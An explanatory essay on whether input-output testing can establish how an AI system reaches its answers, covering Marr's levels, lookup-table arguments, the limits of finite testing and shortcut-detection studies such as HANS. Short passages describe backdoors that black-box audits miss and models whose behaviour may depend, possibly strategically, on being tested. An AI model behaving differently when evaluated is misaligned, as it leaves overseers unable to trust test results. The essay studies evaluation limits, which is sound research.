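# Can behavioural evaluation establish what cognitive mechanisms an AI system uses?

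## What it means to ask how an AI system reaches its answers

Behavioural evaluation, or black-box evaluation, means testing an AI system using only its inputs and outputs. An evaluator sets a problem and marks the answer. A right answer doesn't show how the system reached it. The system may have followed a general procedure, used a shortcut that happens to work on the test, recalled the answer from its training material, or done something with no close counterpart in human thought.

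Two programs that add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 illustrate the difficulty. One works the way schoolchildren do. Given 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, then adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, and prints 85. The other looks up the answer in a table of 10,000 stored sums, one for every pair of numbers in the range. It finds 85 at row 47, column 38, and prints it. A tester who tries all 10,000 pairs will get the same answers from both programs.

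The programs give different results for 123 + 456. The carrying program returns 579, using the same steps as before with one more column, but the table has no entry for that sum. Faults also affect them differently. Erasing one entry from the table makes one sum fail, whereas a fault that makes the other program drop every carry spoils 6,975 of the 10,000 sums. Someone who knows which program is running can predict all of this, but the list of correct answers alone isn't enough to do so.

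The main practical reason evaluators care how a system works is that knowing the mechanism lets them predict behaviour on cases nobody has tested. With modern AI systems, nearly all cases are untested. If a system recognises 100,000 different pieces of text, there are 10<sup>50</sup> possible inputs just ten pieces long. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that evaluators therefore have to use rules of thumb to choose relevant inputs, and that tests chosen this way don't reliably find backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour) and other failures that typical test sets miss.

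### Marr's three levels

The usual terms for the difference between the two adding programs come from the neuroscientist David Marr. In a book about vision, he described a supermarket cash register at three levels (Marr, 1982).

A description at the computational level covers what the machine computes and why. A cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods shouldn't change the total, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item should cancel its price. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition, so one can establish this description without opening the machine.

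The algorithmic level concerns how the machine represents the numbers and what steps it takes. Thirty-seven can be written as 37, as 100101 in binary, or as XXXVII, and the choice affects which properties are easy to see. A power of ten is easy to recognise in decimal but hard in binary, and the reverse is true of a power of two. Even with the representation fixed, there are often several algorithms for the same job. For example, a machine can add by carrying or by looking up the answer in a table.

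The implementation level is the physical machinery. An electronic cash register and a child with a pencil may both add by carrying digits. If so, they share an algorithm and differ only in hardware. Marr held that the three levels constrain one another only loosely, so a full description of one leaves much open about the others.

"Mechanism" here means the representations and steps by which a system turns an input into an output (the algorithmic level). Some writers use the word for hardware, or for a kind of evidence. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a "mechanistic" level of evidence in a scheme that resembles Marr's but doesn't match it. Claims about reasoning are usually claims at the algorithmic level. Someone who says that a system worked out a proof, rather than remembering it, is making a claim about the steps that produced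 the proof, not about whether the proof is correct or which chips ran the program.

### How a language model produces text

Most of the evidence on this subject concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model handles text as tokens, which are chunks of characters that can be whole words, punctuation marks or meaningless fragments. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes a common scheme that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces the pieces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.

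The model converts each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers based on the surrounding text. Keller and Eisenmann explain that the numbers for "bat" might at first carry features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the whole process for each new token.

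A network's weights are the strengths of the connections between its units. There are billions of them, and in ordinary use they stay the same from one question to the next. Its activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular input, so they change with every prompt.

A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets a network's weights. Developers start with a network that is bad at predicting the next token and run it on an enormous body of text, while the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the second stage of training can include further training on selected examples, feedback from human raters, and rewards for answers in mathematics or programming that a computer can check. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding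 AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

Engineers understand the hardware very well, as Keller and Eisenmann point out, and they know the code, which is a series of matrix multiplications that people designed. They can know both without knowing the algorithmic level, because the same code will run with any set of weights, much as one spreadsheet program will calculate a tax return or a league table depending on what is in the cells. What happens to a given question depends on the learned weights, and no programmer chose the procedure that results from them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason why the algorithmic level is particularly relevant to language models.

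(There is a possible confusion here. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that some earlier work applied Marr's levels to the learning process, so that "the algorithm" meant the training algorithm. The question in this debate is about the trained model: what it does with a question once training is over.)

Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before giving a final answer. Developers train models to do this because it helps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds particular improvement in mathematics, coding and science among systems that work this way. A trace consists of tokens, like any other output. The model produces each token through a full pass through its layers, and the trace does not show what happened during that pass, even though it looks like a printout of the computation. Each token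 then becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the trace can influence the answer.

### What an evaluator can see

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and look at the outputs. White-box access gives full access to the system, including its weights, its activations and the ability to train it further. Casper and colleagues, who took these terms from software testing, use "grey-box" for access to limited internal information, such as the probabilities the model gave to different tokens. White-box evidence comes from a system's weights and internal activity, including what happens when a researcher changes them.

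These categories describe who can do which experiments, and outsiders mostly get the least access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that companies often restrict outside evaluators to black-box access, and often give them days rather than weeks. Two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that even this access depends on the developer's discretion. So many people who want to know how a leading system reaches its answers can study only its behaviour.

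Charnock and colleagues count reasoning traces as something an evaluator may see with black-box access, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* classes them as grey-box. The first classification seems better when the question is about mechanism, because a trace is text the model has emitted, and reading it does not show the model's activations.

Black-box access also prevents an evaluator from studying the parts of a system separately, as Casper and colleagues point out. A commercial product usually wraps the model in other software, such as filters that block certain inputs or outputs. If a chatbot declines to answer, the refusal may be evidence only about a filter.

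### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does under particular conditions. The terms come from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Van Duijn and colleagues illustrate them with the false-belief test, in which a child hears that someone moved Maxi's chocolate while Maxi was out of the room, and has to say where he will look for it. A child may fail because she doesn't grasp what Maxi believes or because she didn't understand the wording of the question.

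A language model that has been through only the first stage of training may be unable to reply in the format a test requires, yet still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one. An evaluator who scores only the reply would record a failure. Detecting the competence takes grey-box access, since the evaluator needs the probabilities. Researchers use the term "auxiliary factor" for anything other than the ability under test that affects a score, such as the prompt format or a limit on output length.

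Competence also differs from mechanism. Marr placed Chomsky's theory of grammar at the computational level because it specifies the structure of a sentence but not how anyone works it out. The two adding programs have the same competence for numbers up to 99 but use different mechanisms.

Failures can be as ambiguous as successes. Suppose the carrying program's display has room for only three digits. Given 640 + 720, it computes 1,360 but reports an error because the result doesn't fit. The table program also reports an error, because it has no row for 640. An evaluator who sees only the two errors can't tell that the carrying program found the correct sum.

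### Three separate questions

Arguments about whether AI systems "really" reason often conflate several claims. Someone might read a correct proof from a chatbot, see tidy working above it, and conclude that the system reasoned its way to the proof and is therefore intelligent. This person has made three assumptions, any of which could be wrong even if the others were right: that the working accurately records what the system did, that a correct answer is evidence of a particular method, and that this method is what makes a system intelligent.

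Whether a system's mechanism matters to calling it intelligent depends on what "intelligent" should mean, so more data may not settle the question. Two people who have read the table program's code can still disagree about whether it "can add". Van Duijn and colleagues trace the disagreement over machines to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed a purely behavioural test for thinking, and to the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that no amount of behavioural success would be enough.

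A system's own account of how it works is testimony, and it can be false. An evaluator who could rely on that account would need neither clever tests nor access to the weights. But a programmer could add one line of code to make both adding programs print "I carried the 1" after each sum, and in the table program the message would be false every time. A language model generates a description of its own method token by token, like the rest of its text. The description might still be accurate, but someone has to check it against other evidence.

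The remaining question, whether behaviour can reveal the mechanism, is about evidence. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares the decisions of language models with known patterns in human choice, states a common view that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, but different behaviour does imply different mechanisms. The adding programs demonstrate the first claim. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about using large AI models as models of the human mind, and warns that a good overall match may hide failures on exactly the comparisons an experiment was designed to make. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, meaning that the same evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses.

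The second half is too strong. Two copies of the carrying program with displays of different sizes will behave differently on large sums, even though they add in the same way. A difference in behaviour indicates a difference in mechanism only once the evaluator has ruled out auxiliary factors like the display.

Still, Marr himself thought behaviour could reveal a lot about algorithms, because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of information they need. He and Tomaso Poggio had proposed an algorithm for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, but they concluded that the brain does not use it, mainly because of experiments on what people perceive. The best evidence that their next algorithm was roughly right came from the same kind of experiment. In both cases, behavioural evidence helped them choose between algorithms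 they had already written down. For most of what a large language model does, nobody has a list of candidate algorithms that is known to include the right one.

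## What input and output alone can determine, in theory

Suppose an evaluator had a complete record of a system's behaviour, listing the output for every possible input. No real evaluator has one, but if a question can't be settled with the complete record, no number of behavioural tests will settle it.

The record determines the function, meaning which output goes with each input, but not the algorithm. The two adding programs give different results above 99, but some programs use different algorithms and always give the same results. To sum the whole numbers from 1 to n, one program can add them one at a time and another can calculate n(n + 1)/2. Both give the same answer for every n, so even an infinitely long record would be the same for both. The evaluator can rule out any algorithm that would have given a different answer to any input in the record, but has to choose among the rest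 on other grounds.

Timing would help tell these two methods apart, because adding the numbers one at a time takes about a million additions when n is a million, while the formula always takes three operations. Most of the theory on this subject concerns how far extra information about timing, errors or the size of the machine narrows the choice.

### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table rather than working it out. The setting is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

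The machine's programmers begin with every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. The number of sequences is enormous but finite, because people can type only so many characters in that time. The programmers keep the sequences that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply, and record them on tape. To give the machine a consistent personality, they might write the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give.

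When the test starts, the judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types that conversation's second sentence, B. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one, and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this for the full hour. It can make a clever pun only because one of the programmers thought of the pun and put it on the tape.

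Even a complete record of inputs and outputs that includes response times could come from either a lookup table or a person. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, imagines a judge who asks for 347 + 702 and then for 40,803 divided by 203. A person would probably take longer over the division. McDermott therefore has the table store a time for each character of each reply, so that the machine pauses wherever the person it imitates would have paused.

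Block used his machine to draw a conclusion about what intelligence is, but it also shows that no conversation of limited length can logically rule out a lookup table. McDermott adds that nobody would have to write the table's entries by hand. If someone had a program that modelled a human mind, automatic rules could in principle convert it into a table. Sensible replies from that table would still be evidence that something had worked them out at some point, but not that anything was working them out now.

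### How large the table would have to be

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>470</sup>, different inputs that are 100 tokens long. A lookup table would need an entry for each. A network with a trillion weights, at 16 bits per weight, stores 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits, which is less than one bit for each of the 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> possible three-token inputs.

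Most strings of tokens are gibberish, but a table that left them out would still be enormous. Block assumed that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful 20-word sentences, a figure he acknowledged was arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10<sup>1,500</sup> conversations. He argued that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was challenging a definition of intelligence and a single conceivable counterexample refutes a definition. An evaluator, however, wants to know which mechanisms a real machine might contain, and can rule out any that are too large to build.

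The computer scientist Stuart Shieber turned this thought into a quantitative argument. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, begins with the step from a sample of conversations to a general capacity. If someone throws 100 darts at random at a board that is partly red, and 75 land on red, it is unlikely that red covers less than half the board. Similarly, suppose a machine replies sensibly in at least 75% of k conversations drawn at random from all possible ones. The probability that a machine able to handle fewer than half of all conversations would do this well is below e<sup>−k/16</sup>. That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for 1,000. (For 300 he prints 1 in 10<sup>10</sup>, but his formula gives about 1 in 10<sup>8</sup>.)

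A table that handles half of all possible conversations needs entries for half of them, and the number of conversations grows exponentially with their length. With any limit on storage, a pure table must therefore fail beyond some length. *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) uses a deliberately generous limit of 10<sup>200</sup> bits for the entire universe. English carries roughly five bits of information per word, so a table that size would run out after about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. If the limit were 10<sup>1,200</sup> bits, the table would last for about 800 words. The paper also allows for the time a signal needs to reach the stored entries, which lowers the maximum to 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile, storing a terabit in each cubic centimetre, would last less than six seconds.

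On the same figures, a trillion-weight network that worked purely as a table would run out of space for entries once inputs exceeded about nine words. So if a model of known size responds well to long and varied inputs, the evaluator can rule out pure lookup without looking inside it. This inference about mechanism requires knowing the model's size, which its behaviour doesn't reveal.

The argument also depends on drawing the questions at random from everything someone might ask. Shieber points out that a transcript of a good conversation proves little to an outsider, who can't tell whether the questioner kept to topics the machine was built to handle. Published tests have a similar weakness. The trillion-weight network occupies two terabytes, so it could easily hold a whole test of 10,000 questions and answers, which takes up about 10 megabytes at 1,000 characters each.

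### The compact shortcuts that remain

Excluding the table still leaves every compact procedure possible, including bad ones. Block discusses a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. It looked for key words, which Weizenbaum had ranked. Given "My father is afraid of everybody", it ignored "everybody" and asked what else came to mind about the user's father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. Block suggested that a hybrid, with a fairly small number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well in a Turing test as most people. He also imagined a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body to find out what that person would type. That machine uses no table, and its equations are the same whether it runs for an hour or a year.

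Arithmetic provides a more controlled example. When the digits in a column add up to 9, an incoming carry turns the 9 into 10 and moves on to the next column. A faulty program could let a carry move on through at most three such columns and then drop it. This program would be hardly longer than the correct one and would get only about 1 in 1,400 sums of random 20-digit numbers wrong, but it would return 0 for 99,999 + 1.

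Knowing how small a program can be and still converse well would be useful, because any smaller program would have to make detectable mistakes. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, considers the speculation that any program able to pass a Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, which would make a giant table close to the best possible design. He finds no compelling evidence for this and sees little hope of proving it even if it is true, because mathematicians can't yet prove much better-defined claims about minimum resources. The most famous such claim is P ≠ NP, roughly that some problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check. An evaluator who knows a model's size can exclude the giant table, but no theorem gives the size at which a general procedure becomes possible or a collection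 of shortcuts stops being enough.

### Machines with a known number of states

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore studied how a limit on a machine's size affects what experiments can reveal about it. A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Each input moves it from one state to another, and its output depends on its current state. Moore proved that no finite experiment can identify the machine if the tester doesn't know how many states it has. Whatever inputs the tester has tried, some other machine would have given the same outputs so far but would respond differently later.

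Knowing a limit on the number of states a system has can make a finite test conclusive. For example, a sealed box has one button and one lamp. The lamp starts off, and each press seems to switch it on or off. Without such a limit, a tester can never be sure that the lamp will keep alternating, because the box might contain a counter that stops it at some later press. But if the tester knows the box has at most ten states, ten presses are enough. The tester reads the lamp once before the first press and once after each press, which gives eleven readings, so the box must have been in the same state for at least two of them. After the second of those two readings, the box can only repeat what it did between them. If the lamp alternated throughout the eleven readings, it will therefore alternate forever.

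Moore showed more generally that if any experiment can distinguish two machines with n states each, starting from given states, then one of length 2n − 1 is enough. He also showed that if a machine can get from any state to any other, a tester who knows the maximum number of states it could have can determine all its future behaviour from a finite experiment, and so can work out the smallest machine that would produce that behaviour.

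The real machine may still differ from the smallest one that behaves the same way. A box whose lamp alternates between on and off with each press could have two states, or four states arranged in a ring with the lamp on in every other state. No sequence of presses can distinguish the two boxes. Under the conditions of Moore's theorem, a finite experiment can determine the complete record of inputs and outputs, but that record only specifies a function, which machines with different internal states can share.

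The theorem also gives little practical help with a language model. The model's response depends on the text so far, so each possible text counts as a different state unless someone can show that two texts always lead to the same continuations. Texts of just 100 tokens allow 10<sup>470</sup> states, so an experiment long enough to satisfy Moore's conditions would never finish.

### What psychologists found about mimicry

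Psychologists have been trying to infer cognitive mechanisms from people's behaviour for much longer than evaluators have been trying to do so with AI systems. In a well-known 1966 experiment, Saul Sternberg asked people to memorise up to six digits, then showed them another digit and timed how long they took to say whether it was on the list. Each additional digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds. The natural interpretation is that people compare the new digit with the remembered ones one after another (serially). If they made all the comparisons at once, one might expect the length of the list to matter much less.

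James Townsend showed in *A Note on the Identifiability of Parallel and Serial Processes* (1971) and later papers that this inference doesn't follow. Suppose a serial searcher takes 40 milliseconds on average to complete each comparison, with random variation. A parallel searcher works on all the digits at once but divides a fixed amount of effort among them. With four digits left, each comparison runs at a quarter of full speed, but any of the four might finish next, so the first still finishes after 40 milliseconds on average. The searcher then divides its effort among the remaining three. If the comparison times are exponentially distributed, the two searchers have the same distribution of response times.

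Townsend's result didn't end the matter, because experimenters could change what they measured. Suppose a person must complete two comparisons before answering, and the experimenter can make each one either slow (300 milliseconds) or fast (200), perhaps by blurring one of the digits. Ignoring random variation, the predicted response times in milliseconds are:

| | Serial | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
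| Both slow | 600 | 300 |
| Only one fast | 500 | 300 |
| Both fast | 400 | 200 |

In the serial system, speeding up one comparison saves 100 milliseconds regardless of the other's speed. In the parallel system, speeding up only one saves no time, because the system can't answer until the slower comparison finishes. Townsend and Nozawa (1995) developed this idea into a method that allows for random variation and uses the whole distribution of response times. The method assumes that making one comparison harder doesn't affect the other. A parallel system that moved effort from the easy comparison to the hard one would violate this assumption, so the method excludes many kinds of mimicry but not all.

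Psychologists in the 1970s disagreed about whether people who imagine an object use something like a picture or something like a written description. In *Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978), John Anderson argued that behaviour alone could not settle the dispute and that decisive physiological evidence would be needed. His reason was that each theory combines a format with a process that operates on it, and a change in one can compensate for a change in the other. For example, a theory in which the mind rotates a picture can be matched by one in which the mind stores a description, translates it into a picture, rotates that, and translates the result back. Both theories predict the same answers, provided the two formats preserve the same distinctions.

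Frederick Hayes-Roth and Zenon Pylyshyn both replied in 1979. One of their main objections was that translation requires processing, so a rival model that translates at every step should be slower, or slow down at a different rate as the task gets harder, unless its supporters add the assumption that translation takes no extra time. The claim that behaviour can never favour one format seems too strong to me.

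 Anderson's construction guarantees that a rival exists, but the rival often needs extra assumptions about cost, and experimenters can test some of those.

Errors can also distinguish one procedure from another. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton (1978) studied children's mistakes in subtraction and found that many came from consistent but faulty procedures. A child who always takes the smaller digit from the larger will answer 25 for 52 − 37, and one can predict that the same child will answer 45 for 81 − 46. On problems that need no borrowing, this child gives the same answers as one who subtracts correctly.

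The study of errors carries over directly to language models, but the study of response times carries over less well. A standard model puts every token through the same layers whether the question is easy or hard, so the time per token depends mostly on the hardware and the length of the text. The number of tokens in a reasoning trace is a closer equivalent to response time, but it also depends on how developers trained the model to write.

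### Recovering a network's weights

David Rolnick and Konrad Kording proved in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) that one can often work out a ReLU network's weights, and not just the function it computes, from its outputs alone. These networks are built from units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative number with zero. A graph of the network's output is made of straight lines (or flat surfaces, with more inputs) that meet at sharp bends. Each bend marks a place where some unit switches on or off.

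A network with one input, x, and two units might have an output that is flat until x = 3, rises with a slope of 2 until x = 5, and rises with a slope of 3 after that. A tester who tries enough values of x can locate both bends and infer that one unit switches on at 3 and adds 2 to the slope, while the other switches on at 5 and adds 1. In deeper networks, the boundary where a unit switches on changes direction where it crosses the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer. Rolnick and Kording used this to work out which unit belongs to which layer.

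Some details remain undetermined. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged, as does doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it. These symmetries don't matter much, since the resulting networks do essentially the same calculation. More seriously, the method needs precise numerical outputs for freely chosen numerical inputs, and it doesn't cover every ReLU network. A chatbot takes tokens and usually returns only tokens, and its architecture contains much besides ReLU units.

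Even if an evaluator could recover every weight from inputs and outputs, they would only have what the developer already has, and they still wouldn't know the algorithm. A list of a billion weights specifies every multiplication, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, amount to carrying a digit when the network adds two numbers. Finding that out takes further work on the network's internals.

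### Finite testing

Real evaluators see only a sample of the record. Suppose a condition that changes a system's behaviour occurs with probability 1 in 10,000 per test. The chance that 10,000 independent tests all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 37%. An evaluator needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the condition is as common in use as in testing, it would occur about 100 times a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day.

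The condition may be much more common in use than in testing. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on little snow but whose owner lives somewhere snowy. In his model, the condition occurs in a fraction ε of test inputs and a larger fraction δ of inputs in use. It changes the system's average loss (a score for harm, from 0 to 1) by an amount L. An evaluator draws m test inputs at random and estimates the average loss in use. Srivastava proves that for any estimation method, the expected error in the worst case is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

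The proof compares a safe system with an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the condition holds. If the condition never comes up in the sample, both systems produce the same results, and no single estimate can be right for both. With ε = 1/10,000, δ = 1/10, L = 1 and 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.023. The two systems differ in true risk by at least 0.1, so the unavoidable error is substantial relative to the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

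Srivastava also considers evaluators who choose each question in light of earlier answers. The bound is then (εL/4)(1 − mε), with ε where the earlier bound had δ, and the same numbers give about 0.00002. So this theorem doesn't show that a careful, adaptive evaluator could miss a large risk. To get a large gap, Srivastava has to assume that the deployer holds secret information and rely on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions.

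Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, reaches a related conclusion without a numerical bound. He asks whether good behaviour in a finite set of tests can establish that a model is aligned, meaning that it follows the intended norms in general. He argues that if the model's behaviour can depend on anything correlated with being tested, good results show only that it belongs to a class of models that all behave well under those tests. This dependence can be strategic, but it can also come from overfitting to the style of test questions. He says that tests remain informative about behaviour within the range they cover.

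Both papers are about unseen behaviour rather than algorithms. They are still relevant to mechanism, because an evaluator who can't rule out a difference in behaviour also can't rule out the differences in mechanism that would cause it.

A condition is often rare in tests and common in use, as with the snow. The assumption that two systems match perfectly whenever the condition is absent is much stricter. Training adjusts weights that a network uses for many inputs, so changing its response to one condition may well affect its other responses. Srivastava's relaxed version of his theorem loosens only how much the systems differ when the condition holds, and still requires a perfect match otherwise. He also acknowledges that his bounds concern worst cases and don't imply that typical trained models behave this way.

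His comparison with white-box evaluation is less convincing, because much of the advantage he attributes to looking inside the network comes from having the right inputs. He shows that an evaluator with a sufficiently accurate probe of the network's internals can estimate the risk from a manageable number of samples, but he also gives that evaluator samples of the inputs the system will receive in use. A black-box evaluator with the same samples could run the system on them and measure the average loss directly. To get within 0.05 of the true figure with 95% confidence, this would take about 740 samples by the standard statistical bound Srivastava uses, compared with more than 39,000 by his formula for a perfect probe.

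The least realistic assumption is that the evaluator has no idea where to look. Snow is rare in a random sample of driving conditions, but people who test cars know to include it. If they sample it a tenth of the time, 30 tests have a better than 95% chance of including it. Similarly, a tester who tries 1,000 random pairs of 20-digit numbers on the faulty carrying program has about an even chance of seeing no mistakes, while one who suspects that the program drops long carries can find out with a single sum, 99,999 + 1.

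## Behavioural experiments that test whether success comes from a shortcut

The sum 99,999 + 1 exposes the faulty carrying program because the correct and faulty procedures give different answers. Most behavioural experiments on how AI systems succeed have the same design. The experimenter takes a test that a system does well on and thinks of a shortcut, a procedure that gives right answers on the test without using the general procedure the test's designers had in mind. The experimenter then finds cases where the two procedures give different answers and tests the system on them.

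Psychologists have used this design for over a century. In Germany in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic, read clocks and identify composers, tapping out his answers with a hoof. People suspected that his trainer was signalling to him, but Hans could answer when the trainer was away, and an inquiry in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested whether Hans was getting the answers from his questioners. If so, Hans would need to see a questioner who knew the answer. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Questioners were making small involuntary changes in posture and expression when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when he saw them. According to Melanie Mitchell's essay *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines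 (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Pfungst couldn't hide these signals even when he tried.

### Word overlap in place of meaning

In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The banker near the judge saw the actor" implies "The banker saw the actor". One shortcut is to answer yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. A system using this shortcut would get this pair right, but it would also wrongly conclude that "The doctors visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctors".

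McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems were learning this shortcut from MNLI, a standard set of sentence pairs for training and testing. They counted 2,158 training examples that fit the word-overlap rule and only 261 that contradicted it. About half of those have a negation only in the first sentence, so a system could handle them with a second crude rule about the word "not".

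HANS is a test built from 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. It tests for reliance on word overlap and on two narrower versions of that shortcut, and each shortcut gives the right answer in half of its examples. The nouns could plausibly be either the subject or the object of each verb, so a system couldn't succeed by judging which sentence was more likely to be true.

The best of the four systems was BERT, a 2018 Google language model trained further on MNLI. It scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On HANS, all four systems were nearly always right where the shortcuts gave the right answer. Where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer, accuracy was mostly below 10%, and BERT got 0% on sentences with the subject and object swapped. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the systems were making the specific mistakes that using the shortcuts would produce, rather than just being confused by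 unfamiliar sentences. People recruited online scored only 76% on HANS, but they did about equally well whether the correct answer was yes or no.

BERT still got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", whereas the overlap rule alone would have got them all wrong. The results fit a strong tendency to follow the shortcut, with exceptions for some kinds of sentence.

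In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed that a model's ordinary test score is a poor guide to whether it uses a shortcut. They trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer that chooses the label. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and pairs of copies agreed on the label for 93% of examples on average. On the HANS sentences with subject and object swapped, they scored anywhere from 0% to 66%. The copies had the same architecture and training data, so knowing these isn't enough to tell which procedure a system learned either.

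The copies that did well on HANS also differ internally from those that did badly. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study that grouped the networks by how much performance dropped as one network's weights were gradually changed into another's. These groups were essentially the same as the groups based on HANS performance.

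McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also tried to train the shortcut away. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. They then repeated the training with some types of sentence left out. When they left out passive sentences that do imply the second sentence, BERT got 0% on those. The passives still in its training data were all cases where the answer was no, so BERT had probably replaced the old shortcut with a new one, answering no to passives.

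Researchers still use HANS, mostly to test training methods. In *UNMASK* (2026), BERT with ordinary training still gets only 9.5% of the word-overlap cases right when the answer is no. A method that searches for shortcuts and trains against them raises this to 54%, though results vary widely between runs. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports gains for versions of two newer models, LLaMA and Qwen, again mostly on cases where the answer is no. Both studies used models trained on MNLI or part of it, so neither shows how a current chatbot would do.

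### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Chatbots learn from so much text that nobody can count the examples that favour a particular shortcut. Researchers have instead changed a rule in tasks that are common in the training data, so that a system that answers from memory will be wrong.

Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on altered versions of eleven tasks. One was addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine rather than ten. Someone who knows how to carry needs to change only that step. In 47 + 38, 7 and 8 make fifteen, which is one nine and six left over, so one writes 6 and carries 1, giving 86. A system that relies on remembered base-10 sums will answer 85. OpenAI's GPT-4 was almost perfect at two-digit addition in base 10 and much worse in base 9, although the researchers used separate questions to check that it understood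 the notation. Its performance dropped similarly on most of the other tasks.

GPT-4 still did better on the changed tasks than pure recall would allow. A drop in accuracy alone is also hard to interpret, because people who understand carrying would make more mistakes in base 9 too. The wrong answers are more informative. Answering 85 suggests recall, while 76 suggests that the system was adding in base 9 and forgot to carry.

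Researchers used the same kind of change in a dispute about analogies. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) reported that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, matched or beat people on most of a set of analogy tests. In one type of problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to say what pqrs should change to (the usual answer is pqrt). Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave similar problems to people and to several GPT models using made-up alphabets. If e and m swap places in the alphabet, jkl should change to jke, because e now follows l, but someone relying on the ordinary alphabet will say jkm. In other versions, symbols such as % and & replaced the letters. People did about as well as before, and the models did substantially worse. Mitchell's essay reports that variations on the other tests mostly gave the same result.

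Webb and his co-authors replied in 2024 that the problems with made-up alphabets also required careful counting of positions, which the models were bad at. They reported that GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run code to do the counting. On this view, the models could form analogies but failed because they counted badly. Their success on the original problems still doesn't show a general ability to form analogies, though, because they could have relied on familiarity with the alphabet.

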